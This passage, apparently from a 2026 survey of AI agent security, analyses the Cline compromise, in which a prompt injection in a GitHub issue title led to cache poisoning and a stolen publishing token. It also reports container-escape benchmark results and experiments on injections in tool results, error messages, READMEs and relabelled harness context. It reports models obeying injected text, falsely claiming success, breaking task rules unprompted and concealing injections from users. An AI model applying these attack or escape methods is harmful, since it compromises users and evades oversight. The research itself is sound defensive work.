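Some text doesn't fit any of the available labels. A coding agent may receive rules from its maker, a company, a project and an installed skill, which deserve different amounts of trust. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, point out that models learn fewer than five priority levels and treat all text under the same label equally. They propose that the harness give each instruction a priority number based on its source.

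Current models don't use priority numbers reliably. On 853 tasks with up to 12 priority levels, the best models succeeded less than half the time. The tasks contained no disguised attacks, but a model failed a task if it missed a single instruction that should have applied. Describing the ranking in the prompt is not a dependable substitute for training either. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that on an earlier benchmark, IHEval, models did much worse when instructions conflicted, and that stating the order of priority helped little.

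*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this class of fault "authority confusion", defined as an agent treating text that an attacker influenced as sufficient justification for an action with outside effects. The definition focuses on the action. For example, an email address may be genuine and appear in a document the agent was asked to read, but the user still hasn't authorised the agent to send email there.

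"Confused deputy" has a broad and a narrow use. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it to any authorised agent that injected text steers towards an attacker's goal. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves it for an agent that uses its own permissions for a genuine user who lacks them, such as an employee who asks a company agent for everybody's salary. Correct labels wouldn't prevent the second fault, because the request does come from the user, so the harness has to check what that user is allowed to see.

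### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding harness that developers use in an editor or from the command line. In early 2026, somebody stole a token for publishing its software and issued an unauthorised release. The attack probably began with the title of a bug report.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent, Claude Code, to sort new issues on the project's GitHub page. It ran as a GitHub Actions job that anyone with a GitHub account could start by opening an issue. The agent could run shell commands, write files and fetch web pages.

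Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) explains that the job inserted each issue's title directly into the prompt that contained the maintainers' instructions. The model therefore received a stranger's text labelled as the maintainers', which is a fault in the harness rather than in the model.

A hostile title could ask the agent to install a software package as a preparatory step. The package's address appeared to belong to Cline, but GitHub would resolve it to code in a stranger's copy of the repository. Packages can run scripts while they install, so the agent couldn't inspect the code first. Khan tried this in a separate copy of Cline's repository, and Claude complied every time, although Khan doesn't give the number of attempts.

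The job had little access. Its GitHub token could read the repository and edit issues, and the only other secret it could reach was a key for Anthropic's service. But it shared a build cache with more privileged jobs, including Cline's nightly release job, which held the publishing tokens. A build cache stores downloaded packages so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again.

Jobs can't overwrite an existing cache entry, but GitHub deletes old entries when the cache grows beyond 10 GB. An attacker could therefore fill the cache until GitHub deleted the real packages, then store altered ones under the same names. This became easier in November 2025, when GitHub began deleting surplus entries immediately instead of once a day.

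When the nightly job loaded the altered packages, the attacker's code would run with access to the publishing tokens. Cline used these tokens for test releases, but they also worked for the releases that ordinary users install. This was because the two editor extension stores tied each token to a publisher instead of a single extension, and on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, Cline published its test and ordinary releases under the same package name.

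Khan reported all this to Cline on 1 January 2026 and wrote three more times over the next five weeks, but got no substantive reply. Khan's test copy of the repository was public, and Michael Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, thinks the attacker probably found the method there. Using an AI tool and a public archive of GitHub activity, Bargury established that an unknown account opened an issue with a hostile title in Cline's real repository on 28 January. The account closed the issue about five minutes later and retitled it "user error". Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly release jobs failed in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of a poisoned cache.

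Khan published the flaw on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the agent and began replacing its tokens. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) admits that staff deleted the wrong npm token. They then checked a management page, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one. The next day, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working credentials for Cline. Khan passed the message on, and Cline replied that it had revoked every token.

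On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only addition was a script that installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that the security company StepSecurity noticed the release within 14 minutes, because it came from a user account and lacked the usual record linking it to Cline's source code. Cline withdrew the release after about eight hours and roughly 4,000 downloads, though the number of people affected may be lower. The attacker published nothing through the extension stores.

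The accounts disagree about how dangerous this was. Rizwan calls OpenClaw a legitimate program that poses no security risk, while Likhith warns that it could give an attacker lasting access to the computer. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News, considered the impact low because the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service. Plate's assessment fits the script best. But the potential harm was much greater, since whoever held the token could have put any code into an official release.

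| Stage | Decision that failed | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's title reached the agent as an instruction | Cline put the title in the maintainers' prompt and let anyone start the job | Running the agent only on issues that a maintainer had selected |
| The agent installed a stranger's package | The permission layer allowed shell commands | Tools that can only read, with no shell |
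| Altered packages reached the release job | A job open to strangers shared a cache with a job that held publishing tokens | A separate cache, or no cache for release jobs |
| The attacker obtained a token for ordinary releases | Test and ordinary releases shared publishing rights | A separate package and publishing account for test releases |
| The token still worked eight days after Cline tried to replace it | Staff didn't test whether the exposed token had stopped working | Short-lived credentials that only the release job can obtain |

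Only the first stage is instruction-authority confusion. The next three are overly broad permissions, and the last is trust that continued after the reasons for it no longer held. Removing the shell would have been the most reliable early fix, because it would have worked regardless of the title's contents or how the model interpreted them.

A stronger sandbox around the job would probably not have helped. The job already ran on a temporary machine, and the attacker didn't need to break out of it because the job had legitimate access to the cache. An egress allowlist would have had a similar gap, since the hostile package came from GitHub, which the agent needed for its work.

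Cline's approval process didn't protect it either. The company told Khan that production releases required a maintainer's approval, but this applied only to the release job, and anyone with the npm token could publish without running it. Cline had also been using trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release because it comes from a recognised GitHub job, but npm still accepted the old token. Plate advises maintainers to disable traditional tokens when they adopt trusted publishing, and Cline has since done so.

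By far the most likely explanation is that the attacker got the token through the issue title, because the hostile issue, the failed release jobs and the later use of the token occurred in the order we would expect. Bargury has high confidence in this explanation, while Khan calls it only the most obvious path. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened.

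### Tool descriptions, skills and other carriers

Hostile instructions can also reach the model through a tool's description. When a harness connects to an MCP server, it gives the model a description of each tool so that the model can choose among them. Whoever writes that description can influence the model before it calls the tool, and the user may never see the text. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), attackers can insert or alter tool documentation to steer agents towards malicious resources. This evidence comes from research, so it doesn't show how often attackers use the method.

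The model has to follow a tool's description to use the tool, so the harness should limit what the description can make the agent do. For example, the harness might let the description explain which arguments the tool takes, but require separate authorization from the user before the agent sends a file anywhere.

Skills create a similar problem. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) considers an attacker who publishes a skill containing hostile instructions, which take effect when a user has installed the skill and the agent uses it. The attacker needs no extra permissions, because the agent already has the user's. The user chose to install the skill and expects the agent to follow it, so the skill may be correctly labelled as instructions. The mistake is to let it direct actions unrelated to the user's task. A repository's instruction file can be misused in the same way. In Novee's attack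 on Codex, for example, one stage of a job wrote instructions that a more privileged stage trusted.

Instructions in ordinary messages can also affect physical systems. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nassi and colleagues in which an emailed invitation could let attackers locate a person, steal data and turn on a boiler.

When one agent delegates work to another, the origin of an instruction can be lost. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a finance subagent but omits the restriction that the task is read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and sends the money. It can verify which program is calling, but it can't detect that the request came from a stranger's email. Cline's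 cache had the same weakness, because the release job could load packages without verifying which job had put them there.

To prevent this, the harness should apply the limits of the original task to every delegation. A subagent must never receive more authority than the agent that started it.

### Why these faults are hard to patch

When a model follows instructions in text correctly labelled as untrusted, there may be no code to patch, so the developer's main option is to train the model on examples of the attack. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that identifies who wrote the text from one that has only learned what common attacks look like. The second will resist familiar attacks but may still follow a new one.

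A good score on a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. Ye and colleagues cite research by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers routinely reached a 100% success rate against models with nearly perfect scores on safety tests. Those attackers could adjust their approach after each failure, as a real attacker would. A model's refusals are therefore a poor final barrier, even though individual attempts can fail.

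It can also be unclear who is responsible for fixing a fault. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes security as a responsibility shared by model developers, deployers and users. In the Cline case, Anthropic supplied the model and the program that ran it, Cline chose the permissions, GitHub ran the cache and npm accepted the token. Only Cline could have removed Claude's shell access, though Anthropic could have made the model less likely to follow instructions in an issue title.

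Cline removed the sorting agent and says that any replacement will be read-only, with no shell. It also stopped using the cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials. None of these changes depends on the model detecting a stranger's instructions. Maintainers now have to sort the issues themselves, at least for now.

### What incident reports leave out

Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used an issue title to reach the tokens, but doesn't mention the hostile issue of 28 January. Bargury found that issue only because a public archive had kept a copy after its deletion, and couldn't recover the attacker's scripts, which were also gone. Neither account includes the agent's log for the issue, so outsiders can't check what the model did with the title.

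Public records of the incident cover even less. The title of the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), refers to an unauthorised publication, although the theft of the token was more serious. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* does include the prompt injection, but only as something that "reportedly" happened.

The largest omission from the reports is failed attempts. Bargury found that the same account opened and closed several more test issues between 28 and 31 January, and some of these may have been failures. No report says how many hostile titles the agent received or how many it ignored. Cline examined every release from the period when it was exposed and found no other unauthorised version, but the releases would not show an attack that the agent had resisted.

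## Experiments on container escape

SandboxEscapeBench (2026) measured how often models broke out of a container when told to. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) attacked finished harnesses from outside to test whether the attacks could reach the user's computer.

### A model told to escape

The University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, developed SandboxEscapeBench. UK AISI introduced it on 23 March 2026 in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* as the first systematic test of container escapes. UK AISI also has a smaller benchmark, *SandboxBench*, in which eight of the 15 containment challenges involve escaping from containers.

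In each test, the agent controls a shell inside a container. To pass, it must submit the flag, a short text stored in a protected file on the host. The researchers tell the agent in the prompt that it is helping a security company and that its goal is to escape, so the benchmark measures whether a model can escape, not whether it would try unasked. Requiring the flag guards against false claims of success, which DeepSeek-R1 made in 87% of its failed attempts.

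The host is itself a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container must still escape the virtual machine to reach any real system. A pass shows only that the agent escaped the container.

The researchers planted a known type of weakness in each of 18 scenarios. Four weaknesses are in the orchestration layer (Kubernetes), eight are in the software that sets up and runs containers, and six are in the host's kernel or the container's separation from it. A security expert rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5. A level 1 scenario should take a specialist less than ten minutes, and a level 5 scenario one to two hours. Two other experts rated the scenarios independently, and no two ratings of a scenario differed by more than two points.

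The researchers first tested nine models, with five attempts per scenario and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They later tested newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, and raised the limit to 100 million tokens. The table gives the share of attempts in which selected models retrieved the flag.

| Model | Round | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All |
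|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | March 2026 | 20% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | March 2026 | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | March 2026 | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | March 2026 | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | Later update | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Later update | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
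| GPT-5.4 Pro | Later update | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Later update | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

In March, UK AISI reported that no model had solved the hardest scenarios, but the full results show that Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in two of five attempts at one level 5 kernel scenario. None of the nine original models solved either level 4 scenario.

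In the March result, Claude Opus 4.5 escaped at least once in 10 of the 18 scenarios. Mythos Preview soon did so in all 18. Part of that gain may come from its token limit, which was 40 times higher. But the model also matters, since Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 66% of attempts with the same limit, compared with 84% for Mythos Preview. Because Mythos Preview has solved every scenario at least once, the benchmark has little room left to measure stronger models.

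The expert ratings were a poor guide to which scenarios were difficult for models. Mythos Preview did much better at level 5 than at level 4. Both level 4 scenarios require the agent to exploit another program running on the host. Detecting that program from inside a container may be harder for a model than adapting a published kernel exploit, but this is a guess based on only two scenarios.

### Tokens, hints and giving up

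The average success rate across scenarios rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase added a similar number of percentage points. A model that fails with 100,000 tokens may therefore succeed with a million. Individual scenarios can behave differently. In some, successful attempts all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that the agent needs to do a minimum amount of work. In others, the number varied widely, so several short attempts might do as well as one long one. An operator who stops an agent after a few minutes but keeps restarting it may not gain much protection.

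The researchers also gave GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 hints that identified the weakness. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, the hints helped both models greatly. Without hints, then, the models spent much of their early effort finding the weakness. With more tokens, hints still roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5. An attacker who knows how a sandbox is set up could therefore save some models most of the search.

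A model can score low even if it is able to escape. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5, but in 92% of its failures it stopped before using up its tokens. About 46% of its attempts contained refusal-like language, often a request for proof of authorisation. A different prompt might have kept it going, so its 27% score is weak evidence that a sandbox would contain it.

The newer models often failed because they crashed the sandbox. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, an exploit left the container or the virtual machine unresponsive. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's access. That is reasonable for an escape rate, but a crash could still interrupt other work on the same machine, and the 84% escape rate may understate what Mythos Preview could do in an environment less prone to crashing.

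### Unsafe settings and software flaws

All six scenarios at levels 1 and 2 involve unsafe settings or excessive permissions, such as a privileged container or Docker's control interface exposed inside one. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped from these every time. The flaws in the kernel and container software are all at level 3 or above, so it is hard to tell whether models struggled with them because they were software flaws or because they were harder.

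Level 3 allows a fairer comparison because it contains both types. Two of its scenarios give the container an unnecessary Linux capability, and the other five depend on a software flaw.

| Model | Escapes through an extra capability | Escapes through a software flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 of 10 attempts | 4 of 24 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 9 of 10 attempts | 21 of 25 attempts |

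Claude Opus 4.5 exploited bad settings much more easily than flaws that experts had rated equally difficult, but for Mythos Preview the difference had nearly disappeared. The numbers are small, but the change is large enough to affect how an operator should protect a container. Correcting bad settings is still the first step, because leaving them makes escape almost certain, but it no longer gives much protection if the kernel has a known flaw.

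Models can also find unsafe settings that the people who built the sandbox overlooked. During development, models found four escape routes that the researchers had not intended. Two used default login credentials for the virtual machine, which the container could reach over the network, and two used a different kernel flaw from the planned one. The researchers closed these routes, which they had missed even though they were designing a test of escape.

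The researchers advise developers to treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite NCSC guidance that recommends at least a hypervisor, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges. The benchmark supports the view that a container alone is too weak, but it did not test how well a hypervisor resists escape. Trail of Bits examined that in an informal trial.

According to UK AISI, every successful escape in March exploited a weakness that was already public. The models' training data may have included descriptions of these weaknesses, so the scores are a poor measure of how well the models can find new ones. The tests also had minimal monitoring, and the researchers had made sure that each container had at least one way out.

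### Harnesses attacked by the systems they examine

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system to find its weaknesses. In June 2026, Pasquini and colleagues examined twelve popular open-source agents that run these tests and asked what would happen if the system being tested attacked the agent. They assumed an attacker who controls only that system and knows nothing about the user or the agent.

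Most of these harnesses have an orchestrator, which runs the agent loop and holds the secrets, and a worker, usually a container, which runs the shell commands. Pasquini and colleagues used the default configurations but turned on any optional sandbox or safeguard. They also assumed that users had changed default passwords and reset the workers between jobs.

As a decoy, the attacker leaves encrypted files that seem to contain valuable passwords, together with the only program that can open them. The program works as described and contains no openly malicious code, but it has a deliberate flaw that one of the files triggers. The agent inspects the program, sees nothing wrong and runs it, which gives the attacker control of the worker. The decoy contains no hostile instructions, so a prompt injection filter has nothing to detect.

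Pasquini and colleagues reproduced ten of the agents in a common framework and ran each once with every combination of six models and three decoys. The attacker's code ran in 176 of the 180 runs (97.8%). In the other four, the model refused to start the penetration test. Rashidi describes an earlier benchmark, RedCode, that makes these results less surprising. In it, agents rejected risky operating-system actions more readily than code with subtle bugs.

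Starting from the worker, the researchers gained some form of access to the host in 10 of the 12 harnesses and full code execution on the host in 8. Three of the ten (METATRON, nebula and xalgorix) have no operating-system sandbox to escape, so the attacker was on the host as soon as the decoy ran. The table covers the six harnesses for which the researchers describe a container escape in detail.

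| Harness | Boundary that failed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | The container was privileged and shared the host's network | Root access to the host |
| DarkMoon | Docker's control interface was available inside the container | Root access to the host |
| PentAGI | Docker's control interface was available inside the container, by default | Full access to the host |
| AIRecon | The container shared the host's network and could reach the orchestrator, which did not check who was calling | Code execution on the host |
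| PentestAgent | A writable shared folder held a list of programs for the harness to start | Code execution on the host at the next start |
| RedAmon | A service that starts containers did not check who was calling | Access to the host's network only |

The evidence is less clear for PentestGPT, the tenth harness. The summary of results lists code execution on the host for it, but the list of container escapes does not include it. The researchers found no reliable way to reach the host from Artemis or STRIX.

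All six escapes in the table relied on unsafe settings in software that people already use, and none needed a kernel flaw. The leading models in SandboxEscapeBench exploited this kind of setting every time.

### Why the containers had extra privileges

Penetration-testing tools need more access than most programs. A port scanner may need permission to build its own network packets, and tools that inspect another program's memory also need special rights. Developers therefore give the worker additional Linux capabilities and let its processes run as root inside the container. Each additional right increases what an attacker can do, including how much of the kernel's code they can reach.

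Extra privileges don't always let an attacker escape the container. STRIX's worker has extra network capabilities, but the researchers couldn't reach the host from it. In AIRecon, sharing the host's network was dangerous because the orchestrator accepted unauthenticated messages and could run Python code on the host. The attacker's message reached the model as if the user had typed it, and the model followed it. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that developers grant more privileges than the tools require, sometimes by running the whole container in privileged mode for convenience.

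The researchers suggest putting the few tools that need special rights in separate containers. The agent could use such a container to scan a port, through an interface that offers only the necessary options, but could not run its own commands there. This fits the principle of least privilege well. They did not test the design, and a carelessly designed interface could let an attacker back in.

Most of the paper's authors work for Cracken, which sells an AI security-testing platform and may benefit from doubts about free alternatives. They do list the exact version of each harness, so others can check the findings.

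### What the two experiments measure

SandboxEscapeBench measures how often a model escapes from a container that the researchers deliberately weakened. The study of penetration-testing agents counts products in which human experts found a route to the host. Its figure of 10 in 12 is therefore a share of products, not the probability that an attack succeeds, and isn't directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 84%. The twelve products are also unusual, because they need extra privileges and examine systems that may be hostile. A typical coding harness has less reason to give its container such privileges, though it may well run programs downloaded from strangers.

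The rate of escape in ordinary use depends on how often agents try to escape unprompted and how often their sandboxes contain a weakness they can exploit. Neither study measures this rate, because SandboxEscapeBench fixes both factors by design and the other study relies on a deliberate attacker. In separate AISI tests reported by The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* in July 2026, five models broke the rules of hacking tasks unprompted in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, but those figures include offences such as searching for answers online, so they aren't escape rates.

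## Experiments on instruction authority

Most experiments on instruction authority put hostile instructions in tool results or ordinary files and count how often models follow them. Newer work traces a piece of text through the harness to see which label it has when a model acts on it.

### The same words in a different message

In an informal experiment in 2026, a researcher ran more than 4,000 trials on 42 models, from small open ones to the main commercial ones. In each trial, the model called a tool, for example to look up the weather, and the result included an extra instruction, usually to output a harmless code word. An attack counted as successful if the code word appeared in the reply and the model didn't warn the user about the instruction.

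Claude Opus 5 ignored an instruction in the tool result in all six trials and obeyed the same words in a user message in all six. That is how a model should use role labels. But when the researcher left the text in the tool result and surrounded it with imitation markers for a new user message, Opus 5 obeyed in 33% of trials, and in 83% when the markers used another developer's message format. Removing the markers brought the rate back to zero. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge who is speaking partly by how the text looks, although the researcher did not examine the models' internal activity.

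Across models, how much a request demanded mattered more than its tone. Models complied in 85 of 96 trials (88.5%) when they could add the code word to their normal answer, but in only 33 of 96 (34.4%) when they had to abandon the user's question. An aggressive version of the second request had a compliance rate of 38.5%, about the same as the calm version. The scoring rule favours the first kind of request, which nearly restates the rule. Still, the difference is worrying, because a real attacker usually wants the agent to finish its task and do one more thing.

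The researcher also gave 16 large models a tool for issuing refunds and hid a request for an unjustified refund in a customer's support ticket. The models issued the refund in 34 of 144 trials (23.6%), and 12 of the 16 did so at least once.

Nobody has reviewed this work, and the researcher corrected several scoring and design errors that had changed the main figures. Some models may also have recognised the test, as parts of Qwen3.5's reasoning were about which answer would pass the evaluation. In 86 trials, its reasoning identified the injection 62 times, but the model never told the user and complied 39 times. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but these problems are less likely to explain why identical words had different effects in different messages.

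### Instructions in error messages

An agent has to act on error messages to recover from failures, so it might be more likely to follow instructions in them than in ordinary tool results. *VATS* (Patel and Pai, 2026) tested this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder. The attacker controlled one tool, a code search tool, and used its output to ask the agent to email private project data to an outside address. An attack counted as successful if the model called the email tool with that address. If the model only wrote text, a second model judged whether it had agreed to send the data.

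Patel and Pai report that moving the instruction from a successful result to an error message raised the success rate from 16.7% to 50%. These percentages appear to represent two successes in 12 tests and two in four. Qwen3-Coder showed the opposite pattern, following two of the three instructions in successful results but not the one in the error message. The samples are too small to show that error messages have special authority.

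They then generated variants of the error message automatically and kept the most successful ones. At least one variant worked on every model, hence their headline figure of 100%. Across all variants, about 40 per model, the success rate ranged from 23% for GPT-5.5 to 67% for GLM-5.1. GPT-5.5 flagged the instruction as suspicious in 44% of the cases where it complied, so a warning from the model doesn't mean it has stopped.

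The same attacks failed completely in two finished harnesses, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Codex with GPT-5.5. Patel and Pai say this was probably because the harnesses had their own instructions and safeguards, and because the agents could ignore the broken tool and search code another way. The test changed all of this at once, so it can't show which difference mattered. But it shows that a model's failure rate in a bare test can be a poor guide to its behaviour in a particular harness.

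### Installation instructions

A README is a harder case, because a user who asks an agent to install software normally wants it to follow the README. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) edited 500 real READMEs to include instructions to leak a private file. Their main agent was Claude Computer Use, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with access to a terminal, files and the network. They counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached an outside server, a stricter test than in the other two experiments.

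The attack's success rate reached 85% but depended heavily on how the file was to leave the computer. In tests of seven trials each, uploading the file or copying it to a server succeeded 43% to 100% of the time, while emailing it succeeded at most 29% of the time. The agent may have learned to be careful with email without recognising that an upload can do the same harm. Moving the instruction to a page linked from the README did not prevent the attack, although the success rate fell when the agent had to follow more than two links.

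Kao and colleagues also tested Gemini, GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simulation. They counted a success whenever the model called a function that would have leaked data. Success rates ranged from 46% to 79% and are not comparable with the 85%. OpenDevin, another agent, found the private file and tried to send it, but its sandbox blocked the connection.

Human readers did no better. None of 15 participants, mostly students in technical subjects, identified an injected instruction in 45 README reviews. However, the researchers had asked them to improve the text's clarity and had not mentioned security.

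Used as an automatic detector, GPT-4o flagged 90% of the READMEs that contained a hostile instruction and none of the harmless ones, but it flagged only 30% when the instruction was on a linked page. Kao and colleagues conclude that none of the automatic detectors was reliable. That is fair for linked pages, but GPT-4o did well when the instruction was in the README itself. Every reported rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests very small samples.

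The models in this study are now old, so the 85% is probably a poor estimate for current agents, but the underlying problem remains. When a user asks an agent to install a program, the program's README has some authority, such as to name the packages it needs, but none to have private files sent away. The agent couldn't do its job if the README were labelled as pure data, but labelling it as the user's instructions would grant it far too much authority. Kao and colleagues recommend trusting a downloaded repository less than the user and checking more carefully any instruction to run commands or send files.

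High success rates also don't show how often an agent encounters such a file. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that about 5.1% of two million GitHub READMEs contained text that a person viewing the page would not see. A classifier model flagged 1,528 of 127,995 distinct passages as text that could steer an AI agent. These passages appeared in 1,864 repositories, slightly fewer than one in a thousand. The classifier did not consider the writer's purpose, so the count includes harmless notes to AI tools. It also excludes visible instructions, like most of those Kao and colleagues used.

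### When the harness raises a text's level

In all these experiments, the hostile text stayed in a tool result or an ordinary file. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies harnesses that move such text into a more trusted kind of message. The paper ranks messages at three levels, with system highest, then user, then tool. The system level includes developer messages and any other prompt placed above ordinary user messages, so texts at this level don't all have equal weight.

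For a piece of text *c*, let O(*c*) be its origin level, the level at which it first enters the agent. Let H(*c*, *n*) be the level the harness assigns it in the *n*th context where it appears. Instruction privilege escalation occurs when H(*c*, *n*) > O(*c*).

Suppose *c* is a README's request to run a setup program.

1. The main agent opens the README with a file-reading tool. The text enters as a tool result, so O(*c*) = tool and H(*c*, 1) = tool. The label is correct, and the model can give the request little weight.

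2. The main agent delegates the setup to a subagent. The harness creates a new context and inserts the task as a user message, so H(*c*, 2) = user.

3. The user level is above the tool level, so H(*c*, 2) > O(*c*) and the text has escalated. The subagent sees a request from its user and no sign that a stranger wrote it.

Nothing harmful has happened yet, and the subagent could still refuse. If the harness had put the same text in a subagent's system prompt, the text's authority would have risen from tool level to system level.

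A text's origin level does not show who wrote it. If a hostile contributor edits a CLAUDE.md file, Claude Code loads the text at the user level from the start. O(*c*) is already user, so there is no escalation by this definition, even though the contributor has no instruction authority. A harness that prevents every escalation could therefore still follow instructions from people who have no authority to give them.

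### Levels of project files

The level of a project file depends on the harness that loads it. He et al. determined the levels by examining the harnesses' requests to the model, session histories and source code.

| Level | Text that enters there |
|---|---|
| Tool | A README or other ordinary file that the agent opens with a tool |
| User | CLAUDE.md in Claude Code; AGENTS.md in Codex; GEMINI.md in Gemini CLI; the body of a skill when the agent uses it |
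| System | QWEN.md in Qwen Code; AGENTS.md in Kimi and OpenCode; the descriptions of installed skills; the configuration of installed subagents |

The same AGENTS.md file thus has user-level authority in Codex and system-level authority in OpenCode. A maintainer who accepts a change to the file may not know which harness other contributors will use.

In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined 12 harnesses. They used a language model to search the source code for anything that could enter the context. To confirm each finding, they put a random marker in that content and checked where it appeared in the request to the model. In the version of Gemini CLI they tested, a project's GEMINI.md normally entered at the system level, and at the user level only when the harness discovered it during a task. He and colleagues tested a later version, which may explain why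 the two studies disagree.

Some harnesses also give the model text from outside instruction files. When it started in a repository, the version of Claude Code that Li and colleagues tested added the five latest commit messages, the short notes that describe changes to the code, at the system level. Gemini CLI added the names of the project's files at the user level. Someone who submits a pull request can write both commit messages and file names, so when a maintainer uses an agent to review it, the submitter's words may get system-level or user-level authority before the model has opened a file.

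Codex had a different weakness. It ignored the project's AGENTS.md if an override file was present, so a submitter could add that file in a pull request and replace the maintainers' review instructions with their own.

Li and colleagues found 282 vulnerable sources in the 12 harnesses and demonstrated at least one complete attack on each harness. Their method counts a route as potentially exploitable even if the model ignores the text it receives that way, so the 282 figure measures exposure rather than successful attacks. They report that Codex and Gemini CLI have released new versions to reduce the risk.

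### What escalation changed

He and colleagues tested six harnesses, each with one model. The agent's task was to set up and start a to-do list application from a repository the attacker controlled. Of the 13 attack objectives, four involved stealing data or credentials, three tampering with the system, four disrupting or misusing it, and two gaining remote control. The harmful code was ordinary, undisguised Python, so a model that read it had a fair chance of recognising the danger.

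The first tests used three earlier injection methods, with ten attempts per method. These methods left the hostile text at the tool level. They achieved none of the 13 objectives on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi, one each on Qwen Code and OpenCode, and up to seven on Gemini CLI.

The researchers then induced the main agent to delegate the harmful step, again with up to ten attempts per objective. This tool-to-user escalation achieved all 13 objectives on all six harnesses. The table gives the results without permission checks. "Openly harmful" means that a subagent's system prompt stated the harmful action, and "hidden" means that the prompt only referred to a separate script.

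| Harness and model | Best earlier method | Tool-to-user, success per attempt | Tool-to-system, openly harmful | Tool-to-system, hidden, success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 32% | 0 of 13 | 87% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 100% | 7 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 62% | 8 of 13 | 87% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 62% | 11 of 13 | 65% |
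| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 65% | 7 of 13 | 87% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 73% | 13 of 13 | 87% |

The attacks still achieved every objective on the three harnesses with automatic permission review, where the reviewer could misclassify the relabelled text as the user's approval.

He and colleagues report a mean success rate of 97.3% for tool-to-user escalation, but this counts only attempts in which the text had already escalated. Across all attempts, the mean for the same nine combinations of harness and permission setting is about 65%. On Claude Code, most failures occurred before escalation, because the main agent usually didn't delegate the harmful step. A cautious model can therefore still stop the attack before the label changes.

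The 80.3% figure for tool-to-system escalation covers every attempt, but only for the hidden version and apparently only for the second of two stages. In the first stage, the attacker had to get a hostile subagent installed, which succeeded between 46% and 100% of the time depending on the harness. In the second, the user made an ordinary request and the main agent passed it to that subagent. The whole attack would succeed less than 80.3% of the time on any harness where installation sometimes failed.

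The claim that the models could see the danger is also weaker for the hidden version, where the script was readable but the subagent's instructions gave it little chance to inspect it. In the open version, the attacks succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of objective, harness and permission setting. Claude Code refused every attack tried on it, so even a system-level label didn't make Claude Opus 4.8 carry out a harmful action that it could plainly see.

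Instructions can also reach a higher authority level without delegation, because harnesses can store a goal or a scheduled task and later return it to the agent as a user message. He and colleagues tested four such routes on Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and achieved the 13 objectives through all four.

### Limits of the comparison

The main difficulty is that delegation changes the context as well as the label. The subagent starts fresh, so it doesn't see the rest of the README or anything suspicious that the main agent noticed, and this missing information may explain some of the extra compliance. A better control would be to send the same request, marked as tool output, to an equally fresh subagent, but He and colleagues don't report such a test. The Opus 5 trials do isolate the label, but there were only 12, and the requested output was a harmless word.

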